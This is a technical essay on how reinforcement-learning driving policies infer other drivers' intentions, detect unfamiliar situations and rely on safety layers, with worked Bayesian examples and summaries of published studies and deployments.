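A merge is usually over too quickly for a policy to adapt by gradient steps, but a few seconds of another driver's behaviour give evidence about what she will do next. To use this evidence, the car can keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each driver type, and update it as the driver acts. The policy network takes the belief as an input, so its choices can change with the belief while its weights stay fixed.

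The update uses Bayes' rule. Let $b(z)$ be the probability that the driver is of type $z$, and let $P(o \mid z)$ be the probability that a driver of that type would do what the car has just observed. The new belief is

$$b'(z) = \frac{P(o \mid z)\,b(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(o \mid z')\,b(z')}.$$

### One observation in a merge

In the merge where the reward for going ahead is +1 if the other driver yields and −50 if she doesn't, merging is better than waiting only if the probability that she yields is above 0.980. Suppose 99 drivers in 100 are cooperative and yield with probability 0.995, while the remaining one is assertive and yields with probability 0.5. Before the car has observed anything, the probability that the other driver will yield is 0.990, and the expected reward for merging is 0.49.

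The other car then fails to slow down. A cooperative driver does this with probability 0.1 and an assertive one with probability 0.8, so

$$P(\text{assertive} \mid \text{no slowing}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.075.$$

The chance that the driver will yield falls to 0.958 and the value of merging falls to −1.14, so the car should wait. The driver is still very probably cooperative, but waiting is better once the probability that she is assertive exceeds 3 per cent.

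Using this cue raises the average payoff per encounter from 0.49 to 0.61. A car that knew every driver's type would average 0.74, so the cue provides about half of the possible gain. The calculation assumes that the cue helps predict whether a driver will yield only by indicating the driver's type. In reality, a cooperative driver who hasn't slowed yet may be less likely to yield than one who has.

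### A driver who fits neither type

Suppose the driver slows down and then speeds up again, perhaps because she was looking at her phone and has just noticed the gap. When she slows, the probability that she is assertive drops from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the apparent value of merging rises to 0.69. When she speeds up, the software can only count this as another failure to slow. The probability rises to 1.8 per cent, which is still below the 3 per cent threshold, so the car merges in front of an accelerating driver, although it would have waited if she had never slowed.

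The arithmetic is correct, but the list of types is incomplete. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the list, so when none of them fits, the closest one can still end up with nearly all of it. The problem gets worse the longer she slows down before speeding up, because the car assigns a steadily higher probability to her being cooperative.

### How much is it worth to infer a driver's type?

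Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, measured the benefit of inferring other drivers' internal states in simulation, building on a preliminary study, *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017). Their car must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within 1,000 metres. The other drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a rule for changing lanes. Each driver has eight hidden parameters, such as desired speed, following gap and politeness, with values ranging from timid to aggressive.

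The software infers these parameters with a particle filter, which keeps up to 5,000 guesses for each driver. It simulates every guess one step ahead and gives more weight to those that match what the driver then does. The car plans by searching through simulated futures instead of using a trained policy, so the study tests the value of these weighted guesses rather than any RL method.

The researchers compared five planners. One assumes that every driver is normal. Another treats each driver's parameters as if they were redrawn at every moment, so it never learns about individual drivers. A third acts on the average of its current guesses about the parameters. The fourth, QMDP, weighs all the guesses but assumes that the true parameters will be known after the next step. The fifth, POMCPOW, accounts for uncertainty throughout its plan. A planner given every driver's true parameters provides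 an approximate upper limit on performance.

Vehicles cannot crash in this simulator, so the researchers counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed to below 15 m/s. The planner that assumed normal drivers often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. The planner that never learned could be very safe, but it succeeded in no more than 80 per cent of runs. Compared with these two, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. Each result came from 5,000 simulated runs.

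How much the inference helped depended on whether a driver's habits were correlated. When one underlying level of aggressiveness set all eight parameters, observing a few of them revealed the rest, and even the planner that used average guesses came close to the upper limit. When the parameters were independent, so that a driver's speed gave no clue to how polite he was, POMCPOW did clearly better than the simpler planners but still fell well short of the limit.

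In the main tests, the drivers came from exactly the range that the planners assumed. Sunberg and Kochenderfer then widened the real range but left the planners' assumptions unchanged. At the widest setting, drivers kept gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the planners assumed 1 to 2 seconds. Performance dropped considerably, and the planners fell further behind the all-knowing one. Assuming a wider range than the real one reduced performance only slightly, so the researchers advise designers to start by assuming too wide a range. This helps with drivers who are more extreme than expected, but every driver in the test followed the same two rules, so none of them slowed down and then changed his mind.

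### Training a network to infer driver types

A policy trained by RL could learn to infer driver types on its own if its input includes past observations, but the reward gives it only an indirect signal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to infer driver types, using the true types from the simulator as labels. The policy also receives the true types during training, but in the test it receives the second network's predictions.

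The ego vehicle has to turn right from a side road into the far lane of a busy two-lane road. Half of the drivers are conservative and yield to the ego vehicle, and half are aggressive and ignore it. When they notice the ego vehicle, both types close the gap to the car ahead, conservative drivers to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size and aggressive drivers to between 0.4 and 0.7. A value between 0.5 and 0.7 is equally likely for either type, so a single gap identifies the driver's type only a third of the time.

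Ma and colleagues compared this design with ordinary RL and with two versions in which the policy and the inference network shared some layers. Keeping the networks separate raised the success rate by 140 per cent with one kind of network and by 70 per cent with another. Sharing layers helped less, probably because the two tasks required conflicting changes to the shared weights. Even the best combination completed only about 30 per cent of turns. In most of the other runs, the ego vehicle waited because the traffic was too dense for a safe turn.

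The researchers also tested the policies with different proportions of aggressive drivers and with gaps drawn from wider or narrower ranges. The advantage of separate networks grew as more of the drivers became aggressive. But they reported each method's success relative to the average of all the methods in the same traffic, which shows which method did best but not how far performance fell. Every driver in these tests was still one of the two types from training.

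A policy trained with the true types gets no practice at handling wrong guesses. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, Kamran addresses this by corrupting the true intentions in some training situations. He reports that the resulting policy can transfer to simulated merges with new driving styles. In a test built on recorded motorway merges, a related policy succeeded every time and tolerated wrong predictions of intention. But a safety layer also blocked actions unless an emergency manoeuvre would remain possible under worst-case assumptions, so the perfect score does not show how well the inference works by itself.

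### Preparing for a sudden change of belief

A correct belief about how a person will behave is of little use if it comes when the car has no good options left. *Contingency planning* prepares an alternative in advance. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022), in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, trained two policies for a left turn across oncoming traffic. The first learns to cross as quickly as it safely can. The contingency policy has the same reward, minus a penalty for driving at speeds similar to the first policy's, and it learned to drive more slowly.

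The contingency policy may have to take over halfway through a manoeuvre that it would never have started, so the researchers began half of its training runs in situations the fast policy had reached before the crossing point. While the car drives, a planner simulates both policies against the driver types that still fit the observed speeds and picks the policy with fewer predicted collisions. It repeats this at every step, so control can switch between the policies as the belief changes.

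Both policies trained only among aggressive drivers, who ignore the ego vehicle. The test used 200 combinations of aggressive drivers and cooperative drivers, who slow down when the ego vehicle approaches but do not stop completely. The last column gives the average length of successful runs, calculated from the reward of −0.1 per time step.

| Controller | Success rate (%) | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
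| Fast policy alone | 49.6 | 12.0 |
| Contingency policy, no takeover practice | 88.5 | 15.0 |
| Contingency policy, with takeover practice | 95.4 | 14.7 |
| Both policies and planner, no takeover practice | 89.0 | 13.8 |
| Both policies and planner, with takeover practice | 100 | 12.4 |

The fast policy failed about half the time when it met drivers more considerate than those in its training. This is probably because a car that slows down is still approaching the crossing point when the drivers in training would already have passed it. Takeover practice was also essential, since the contingency policy with this practice did better on its own than the full system did without it.

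Cooperative drivers were new to the two policies, but the planner had an accurate model of both driver types and only had to identify which one it was facing. If a driver matched neither model, the planner's rule would leave it with no type to simulate. Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's predictions are simple. They also averaged four runs with the same random seed, which gives little idea of how much the results would vary between training runs.

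### Inferring whether the model fits at all

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed a remedy for people who do not fit the model. The robot also infers how well its model describes the person in front of it, and when the fit is poor, it predicts a wider range of movements. The model gives each possible action $u$ in situation $x$ a value $Q(x,u)$, such as how directly it leads to the person's presumed destination, and predicts

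$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

The person almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is large, and every action is equally likely when it is zero. Economists and psychologists usually treat $\beta$ as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. For example, a person who steps round a puddle is behaving sensibly even if the robot has no record of the puddle.

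Suppose a pedestrian can walk straight on, with a value of 0, or veer off, with a value of −1. At $\beta = 10$, the model gives veering a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and at $\beta = 0.05$ about 0.49. If the robot initially assigns 99 per cent probability to $\beta = 10$ and 1 per cent to $\beta = 0.05$, seeing the pedestrian veer once raises the probability of $\beta = 0.05$ from 1 to 99 per cent. In practice, the robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities at every time step.

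The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying around them. They compared a quadcopter that adapted $\beta$ with ones that kept it fixed at 10 or 0.05. When the quadcopter knew where people were going, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's map, the adaptive one kept further away from them than the other two did and arrived sooner. When people headed for a destination the quadcopter did not know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

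The quadcopter with permanently low confidence surprisingly flew closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because a very wide prediction spreads the probability thinly. The planner accepts any position with a collision probability of up to 1 per cent. If a person could be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square flight area, the chance that she is within the 0.3-metre square that counts as a collision would be only 0.7 per cent, before any allowance for flight errors. Whether a wide prediction is safe therefore depends on how the planner uses it.

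Fisac and colleagues tested a slow quadcopter with recordings of walking people, who could not react to it. They assumed that people would not make room for the robot. In a busy merge, this assumption could leave a car waiting indefinitely.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, adapted the idea to driving. Their car infers whether the other driver is leading or following, and how well either role describes him. A safety monitor calculates the situations in which a collision would be unavoidable if the other driver did the worst thing he could. While the model fits, the monitor guards only against actions that the model rates as reasonably likely, which lets the car merge into a roundabout in front of someone who is making room. When neither role fits, it again guards against anything the other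 car can physically do. Tian and colleagues report that their monitor was less conservative than traditional ones on real traffic data. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) also uses confidence in the model to update safety limits in real time, and demonstrates this with two driving examples.

A more recent planner, described in *Driving is a Game*, uses confidence to choose between two predictions for each nearby vehicle. The first comes from a network that ignores how the vehicle will respond to the ego vehicle. The second adjusts the first by repeatedly working out each vehicle's best response to the others. If the adjusted prediction matches the vehicle's actual movement better, the planner relies on it more and drives more assertively. Otherwise, it falls back on the original prediction and drives more cautiously. The complete planner did 11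 per cent better than earlier ones in interPlan's lane-change scenes, though this figure does not measure how much the confidence estimate contributed.

This confidence only compares the two predictions with each other, so it has the same weakness as the belief over two driver types. Suppose the planner is designed for errors of about 1 metre, and a car ends up 5 metres from the adjusted prediction and 6 metres from the original one. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the adjusted prediction a probability of 99.6 per cent, although both were badly wrong. Fisac and colleagues' approach avoids this because it includes the possibility that the person could do almost anything.

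### The cost in caution and time

Adding such an option to the merge has both a benefit and a drawback. Suppose the designers assume that 1 driver in 100 is unpredictable, slowing at random and yielding half the time, and that the rest are split between cooperative and assertive as before. The chance that the driver who slows and then speeds up will yield is now 0.973. Merging is worth −0.37, so the car correctly waits.

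If every driver belonged to one of the two original types, about 9 per cent would still slow and then fail to slow, and nearly all of these would be cooperative. The car would now wait for all of them. The result also depends on the assumed share of unpredictable drivers. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, the car would no longer merge without first seeing the other driver slow down. Designers have little data for choosing between these two figures, because the unpredictable category covers behaviour they have not identified.

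Inference also takes time, and a long run of reassuring behaviour makes a belief slower to change. In the original two-type merge, suppose the car checks the other driver every half second. If she has slowed at four checks in a row, the car needs four contrary checks, or two seconds, before it decides to wait. Even in the slow traffic of Bouton and colleagues' merge, a car covers 10 metres in that time. Fisac and colleagues reduce this delay by letting the belief drift back towards even odds between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. But this also discards useful evidence about people who are consistent.

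Whatever method a policy uses to update its predictions about a person, it cannot respond until the person does something informative. If two drivers behave identically until half a second before a collision, the car has half a second to tell them apart and react. It can gain time by slowing down or keeping a larger gap, but it has to do so before it knows which driver it is dealing with.

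## Can a car recognise behaviour it was not trained for and stay safe?

A car can become more careful without working out what another driver is doing. It may be enough for the software to detect that the situation is unlike those in its training and switch to something simpler, such as a rule that stops the car. This requires reliable detection and a response that is still safe when the switch happens. A safety layer does not depend on detecting unfamiliar situations, because it checks every action against the worst behaviour its designers allowed for.

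### Disagreement between networks

A common way to warn a car that a situation is unfamiliar is to compare estimates from an *ensemble*, a group of networks that all learn the same task. Bouton and colleagues' merging policy used a single network to estimate the return from each action. An ensemble might use ten, each with different random starting weights and a different random selection of the training data. Training on plenty of experience of a situation brings the ten estimates close together. In unfamiliar situations the networks have had no such training, so their estimates tend to differ.

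Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, build each network from two parts to help preserve these differences. Network $k$ estimates the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a).$$

Training adjusts $f_k$ but leaves $p_k$ at its random starting weights. Where there are training data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$. Elsewhere, $p_k$ still affects the total, and because it is different in every network, the ten estimates tend to differ too. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of this effect. If the variance of the estimates exceeds a chosen limit, the software treats the decision as unfamiliar.

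Disagreement between the networks is different from randomness in the outcome. Suppose again that the reward for a merge is +1 if the other driver yields and −50 if she doesn't, and that 99 drivers in 100 yield. Ten well-trained networks should all value the merge at about 0.49, so they hardly disagree. But the reward for any single merge is either 1 or −50, with a standard deviation of about 5, and more training would not reduce that. With an unfamiliar kind of driver, half the networks might predict 1 and the other half −50, with no randomness in any one network's prediction. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance, *aleatoric*, and the second, which comes from lack of knowledge, *epistemic*.

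To measure both, Hoel and colleagues train each network to estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Let $Z_{k,\tau}$ be network $k$'s estimate of the return at quantile $\tau$, so that $Z_{k,0.1}$ is the return that outcomes fall below a tenth of the time. The software trusts a decision only if

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\tau}\big[\mathbb{E}_k Z_{k,\tau}\big] < \sigma_a^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{Var}_{k}\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau Z_{k,\tau}\big] < \sigma_e^2 .$$

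The condition with $\sigma_a$ averages over the networks and limits the spread of possible outcomes, while the condition with $\sigma_e$ averages over the outcomes and limits the disagreement between networks.

### Tests with faster traffic

The ego vehicle in this study is a simulated 12-metre lorry that must give way to crossing traffic at a junction where obstacles block part of its view. At each step it can go, hold its speed or stop. It receives a reward of 10 for crossing and a penalty of 10 for a collision or near miss. The other cars have target speeds between 10 and 15 m/s, and Hoel and colleagues made them ignore the lorry so that its mistakes would more often cause a collision. If a decision fails either condition, a backup rule stops the lorry before the junction, provided it still has room to stop.

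These are the results in familiar traffic, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 tests each:

| Limits in force | Collisions (%) | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| Randomness ($\sigma_a$ = 1.5) | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| Stricter on randomness ($\sigma_a$ = 1.0) | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| Randomness and disagreement ($\sigma_a$ = 1.5, $\sigma_e$ = 1.0) | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Adding a limit on disagreement between the networks removed the last collisions and lengthened each crossing by about 2 seconds, whereas tightening the limit on randomness lengthened it by 24 seconds. Only about 3 collisions in 1,000 tests were left to remove, so this result rests on very few events. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks never learn to agree about them.

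To test unfamiliar behaviour, the researchers raised the crossing cars' top speed in steps from 15 to 25 m/s. They started the lorry close to the junction with a clear view, so that hidden cars could not affect the result. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions increased considerably. With a strict limit, collisions fell to almost zero, but the lorry more often failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed. In one example, the lorry waited for a car approaching at 23 m/s when the limit applied, but pulled out in front of it without the limit.

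The ensemble therefore detected behaviour outside the training range. But the networks receive speed as an input, and 23 m/s was higher than any crossing car's preferred speed in training. Behaviour that looks normal until the last moment would be a harder test.

The limit is difficult to set. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) chose theirs by observing a trained policy in familiar traffic. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. This ratio averaged about 0.04, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so they set the limit at 0.2. A limit of 0.15 would have rejected about 1 familiar decision in 100, or one every 25 seconds at the policy's four decisions a second. They report that with the 0.2 limit, the fallback prevented all collisions in familiar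 traffic and most in unfamiliar traffic. This method controls false alarms, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar situations the ensemble will miss.

A policy can also drive well in familiar traffic even if its detector is faulty. In the 2021 study, $\beta$ and the number of networks had little effect on how well the policy drove in familiar traffic. When either was too small, however, the networks' estimates were too similar for the ensemble to recognise the faster cars as unfamiliar. A very large $\beta$ also causes problems, because it makes it hard for $f_k$ to compensate for $p_k$. More networks improve the estimate but take longer to train. Training took 12 hours for a single conventional network and 96 hours for ten networks that estimated both kinds of uncertainty.

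The same approach worked on a simulated motorway in Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*. In situations far from its training, the ensemble's uncertainty was high, so the car defaulted to staying in lane and braking at 4 m/s², while a conventional single-network policy led to collisions.

### Unfamiliar roads and requests for help

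Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* that ensembles can also help choose a path, though they used imitation learning rather than RL. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a proposed path. One version of the planner scores each path by its lowest estimate from any network, then picks the path with the highest score.

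Suppose three networks score one path −1, −1 and −8, and each scores a second path −4. The first path has the better average (−3.3 against −4), but the cautious planner chooses the second, which no network scores below −4. A planner using only one of the networks that scored the first path −1 would have chosen that path, with no sign of a problem.

Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one simulated town and tested them on roads unlike any in it. On roundabouts, the cautious planner succeeded in 42 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for a similar planner with a single network. On hills, the rates were 87.5 and 70 per cent. They also collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. Disagreement within the ensemble helped predict crashes, but the single network's estimate of how likely its path was did not.

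In a further version, the car asked an expert for a demonstration whenever disagreement was high and learned from it while driving. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but the researchers warned that it needed many of them and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. All these tests created unfamiliar situations by changing the roads. A car also has time to ask for help on an empty roundabout, but not when someone swerves towards it.

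*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) describes a second network that predicts how many time steps remain before the car collides or leaves the road. The policy takes this forecast as an extra input. The researchers added the forecast to five RL algorithms and gave each a score for safety violations, where lower is safer. In scenes from Waymo's recordings, the average violation score fell for four of the five, for example from 1.96 to 1.25, but never to zero. In nuPlan scenes it fell for three and more than doubled for the other two. The forecasting network learns from violations that occurred in training, so it is better suited to recognising familiar dangers early than to detecting new ones.

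### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks shows that they lack data, but not that their data are wrong. If only 95 in 100 real drivers yield in the merge, rather than 99 as in the simulator, all ten networks still favour merging when the car should wait. They agree because they were trained on plenty of data for these positions and speeds. Their estimate of randomness is also wrong because it describes the simulator's drivers, giving a standard deviation of 5 when the true figure is 11.

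Adding more networks would not help if they all trained in the same traffic. In IDM traffic, for example, they would all learn that a car directly behind brakes in time. Training some of them with other traffic models might help, because the networks could then disagree where the traffic models differ. The networks would still agree about any driving habit that all the models left out.

A detector can also miss behaviour because its input leaves out the relevant evidence. Hoel and colleagues' networks, for example, receive only the latest observation, so they cannot detect that a car has been weaving. Surprise measures, which compare each prediction with what happened next, could expose the error, but only after the person has started to do something unexpected.

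### Why stopping is not always safe

Even a correct warning may come too late for the car to stop. The lorry in the junction study brakes at no more than 3 m/s², so it needs about 8 metres to stop from 7 m/s and 37.5 metres from 15 m/s. If it is too close to stop before the junction, Hoel and colleagues' backup rule lets the policy keep driving, however much the networks disagree. They chose this rule because a lorry that always stopped could end up standing in the junction and cause more collisions.

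For example, suppose the front of the lorry is just entering a crossing lane 4 metres wide at 7 m/s. If it brakes, it stops 2.3 seconds later and 8 metres further on, with its 12-metre body blocking the lane. If it keeps going at the same speed, its rear clears the lane in the same 2.3 seconds. Braking also gives the driver behind less time to react, and a stopped car on a motorway is a hazard.

A car needs more than one way to get out of a dangerous situation. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues trained a main policy to turn left across oncoming cars and a second policy to make the same turn differently. The oncoming cars all moved at a constant 20 m/s. The reward was −0.1 per time step and −5 for a collision, so the main policy learned to speed up and turn in front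 of the first car.

The second policy had the same reward, plus a penalty for resembling the main one:

$$R_{\text{similar}} = -\frac{\alpha}{M + \delta}.$$

Here $M$ measures how much the two policies differ in how often they drive at each speed. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the second policy receives a penalty of 10 at the end of the run if it drives at each speed as often as the first ($M = 0$), but only 0.9 if $M = 1$. The second policy learned to slow down and turn between the oncoming cars. It did not switch to a different manoeuvre when $\alpha$ was below a critical value.

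To simulate uncertainty about the first oncoming car's position, the researchers increased its collision radius by 50 per cent. The main policy's performance dropped sharply, but the space that the second policy used remained safe. Every car still kept a constant speed, so the test did not include unexpected behaviour. The fallback of turning between two cars is safe only while the gap stays open, and it could be worse than the original plan if the second driver accelerates. A second policy is useful when it is likely to fail for different reasons from the main one, but the penalty only encourages the policies to differ.

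Lecerf and colleagues left switching between the policies to later work; their contingency planner is one way of doing it.

### A safe following distance

Safety layers do not depend on the policy noticing anything. The best-known rules for them are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap that should prevent a collision even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

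$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The formula assumes the worst case for both cars. The following car, at speed $v$, accelerates at $a$ throughout its reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b$. The first three terms add up to the distance it covers before it stops. The last term is the stopping distance of the car ahead if it brakes from speed $v_f$ at $b_f$, the highest rate the designers allow for.

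For example, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 metres and the car ahead covers 14.06 metres, so the minimum gap is 25.7 metres. The next table shows how this gap changes under different assumptions about the car ahead, including a car that hits something and stops dead, and slow traffic in a dense merge.

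| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Gap at 15 m/s (m) | Gap at 5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 | 6.0 |
| Stops dead | 39.8 | 7.3 |

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² when the designers allowed for 8, a gap of 25.7 metres is 2.8 metres too short. A following car that does no better than the designers assumed would then hit it at about 17 km/h. The following car can probably brake harder than the assumed 4 m/s², and at 8 m/s² it would stop with room to spare. This gives some extra margin, but the designers can't count on it on a wet road.

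Assumptions about pedestrians are harder to justify because people can change direction almost instantly. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller extended RSS to junctions without traffic lights. Their car may approach a place where its path crosses someone else's only if it can still stop in time or is certain to get through safely. They assume that a pedestrian can instantly reach 5.02 m/s, a fast run, which was the 99th percentile in a set of recordings from German junctions. About 1 per cent of the recorded values were higher. The researchers dismissed the highest, 15.07 m/s, as an obvious outlier. Some of these higher values may be measurement errors, but others may be people sprinting, and the guarantee does not cover anyone who runs faster than the limit.

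Wang and colleagues also state that RSS is meant to guarantee only that the car never *causes* a collision. A car that keeps the required distance can still be hit from behind or by someone who runs a red light. The distinction helps assign responsibility, but who was at fault matters less to passengers.

### Checking everywhere another car could go

A safety layer can also calculate a *reachable set*, which contains every place another road user could be at a given moment. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and cannot brake or accelerate at more than 8 m/s², it will be between 6 and 14 metres further on after one second, and between 6.25 and 36 metres after two. The ego vehicle can safely cross any area outside the range at the relevant moment. The calculation doesn't need to estimate how likely each movement is, so it covers manoeuvres that nobody has recorded, as long as they stay within the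 braking and acceleration limits.

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff put such a layer around an RL policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. The policy can choose from 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, usually every 0.4 seconds. The layer works out the path for each combination and adds an escape manoeuvre to the end. In this manoeuvre, the car either brakes to a standstill or, to avoid stopping halfway across a junction, accelerates out of it and then brakes.

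The layer rejects any combination whose path, including the escape, could bring the car into conflict with another vehicle. The policy then chooses from those that remain. If none remain, the car carries out the escape attached to its previous action, which the layer has already checked. A safe option is therefore always available as long as other vehicles stay within the assumed limits. The layer also operates during training, so the policy learns which actions it will be able to use.

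The researchers tested this on recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen. In each scene they replaced one vehicle with the ego vehicle and gave it the same destination. They compared the full layer with a version that only checked conflicts within lanes and with a policy without safety checks. "Arrived" is the percentage of test scenes in which the car reached its destination, and "caused" is the percentage in which it caused a collision.

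| Junction | No checks: arrived | No checks: caused | Lane checks: arrived | Lane checks: caused | Full layer: arrived | Full layer: caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9 | 4.1 | 75.8 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| Frankenburg | 44.4 | 7.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Heckstraße | 75.0 | 1.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 0.0 |

The car with the full layer never caused a collision, but it failed to arrive in at least 70 per cent of scenes at every junction. The human drivers it replaced had all arrived, because the destination was set as the place where each of them ended up. Safety checks do not have to slow a car this much. At two of the junctions, the lane checks alone increased arrivals and reduced collisions, perhaps because the policy learned faster with fewer bad options.

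The zeros exclude crashes that other vehicles caused, such as by hitting the car from behind. Krasowski and colleagues did not report how many of these there were. Such crashes may be more common in log replay than on a real road.

The test favoured the layer in other ways. The researchers removed pedestrians and cyclists, gave the car exact positions and speeds for every vehicle, and excluded scenes that began in an unsafe state. They also left out a fourth, more complex junction because the car mostly stood still there.

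### Room to move

Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low arrival rate mainly to cautious assumptions. Their layer does not account for traffic rules, so it has to allow for cars that pull out when they should give way. They expect that adding the rules would let the car make more progress, which is very likely true. But a layer that assumes other drivers will give way no longer protects the car from those who don't. If a driver breaks the rules and a crash follows, the layer's guarantee still formally holds, because such crashes count as the other driver's fault.

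In dense traffic, even modest assumptions can prevent a car from moving. With the RSS values above, a car merging at 5 m/s needs 5.7 metres in front of it and 5.7 behind, so a car 4.5 metres long needs a gap of about 16 metres. In Bouton and colleagues' merge, some cars were less than 2 metres apart. The ego vehicle could merge under this rule only if another driver made a lot of room, and it might have to edge forward to persuade anyone to do so.

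Pedestrians cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues require the car to be clear of a crossing at least half a second before a pedestrian could reach it. They assume that someone standing 5 metres away could reach it in one second, which leaves the car half a second to get through. The car will usually have to wait, even if that person is only chatting to a friend. When parked cars or buildings hide the road, the car may never be able to guarantee that it can pass safely. Wang and colleagues then let it creep forward at about 1 m/s, if necessary into the area where paths cross, until it has a better view. They regard this as compatible with RSS, but a fast cyclist could still hit the car.

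A designer can partly avoid this drawback by widening the assumptions only when a person stops fitting the model, as confidence-aware prediction does. An ensemble could also help. Hoel and colleagues point out that the safety layer has to intervene less often if the policy itself avoids unfamiliar situations. They thought a real vehicle would probably still need such a layer, and considered it an open question whether a learned policy's safety could be formally guaranteed.

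## What do public roads show, and what would count as proof of safety?

Waymo's robotaxis alone have driven more than 320 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel. No simulator can match that record for realism, because real people produced all the behaviour in it. It is much less clear what the record shows about RL, because a deployed car combines a learned policy with many other parts.

### Reinforcement learning in deployed cars

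Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways its driving software learns. In a simulator, the software learns by RL, with help from a second system, the Critic, that assesses its driving. On the road, the Critic flags poor driving by the fleet, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the software to learn from. The resulting large models are too slow to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

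According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, and itself uses techniques such as RL. Waymo also considers log replay insufficient. Its simulated traffic reacts to the car, and Waymo (2026) has demonstrated a generated scene in which a wrong-way vehicle approaches. But these accounts don't specify the reward, the mix of simulated drivers or the proportion of training that uses RL.

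Tesla's FSD (Supervised) needs a human driver to watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39* describes its core as a neural network that imitates good human driving. Tesla upgraded a further stage of training, RL, in version 14.3, according to release notes that Electrek reprinted. A fuller copy of the notes, in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, lists RL training on hard examples from Tesla's fleet and improved responses to drivers who violate right of way. The notes include no failure rates.

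NVIDIA offers a driving model called Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use and says it used RL in the last stage of training. However, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests, among other uses, using the model offline to teach smaller models that run in the car. Its release is therefore not evidence that an RL policy is driving any particular vehicle.

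When such a system fails, the policy may not be responsible. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

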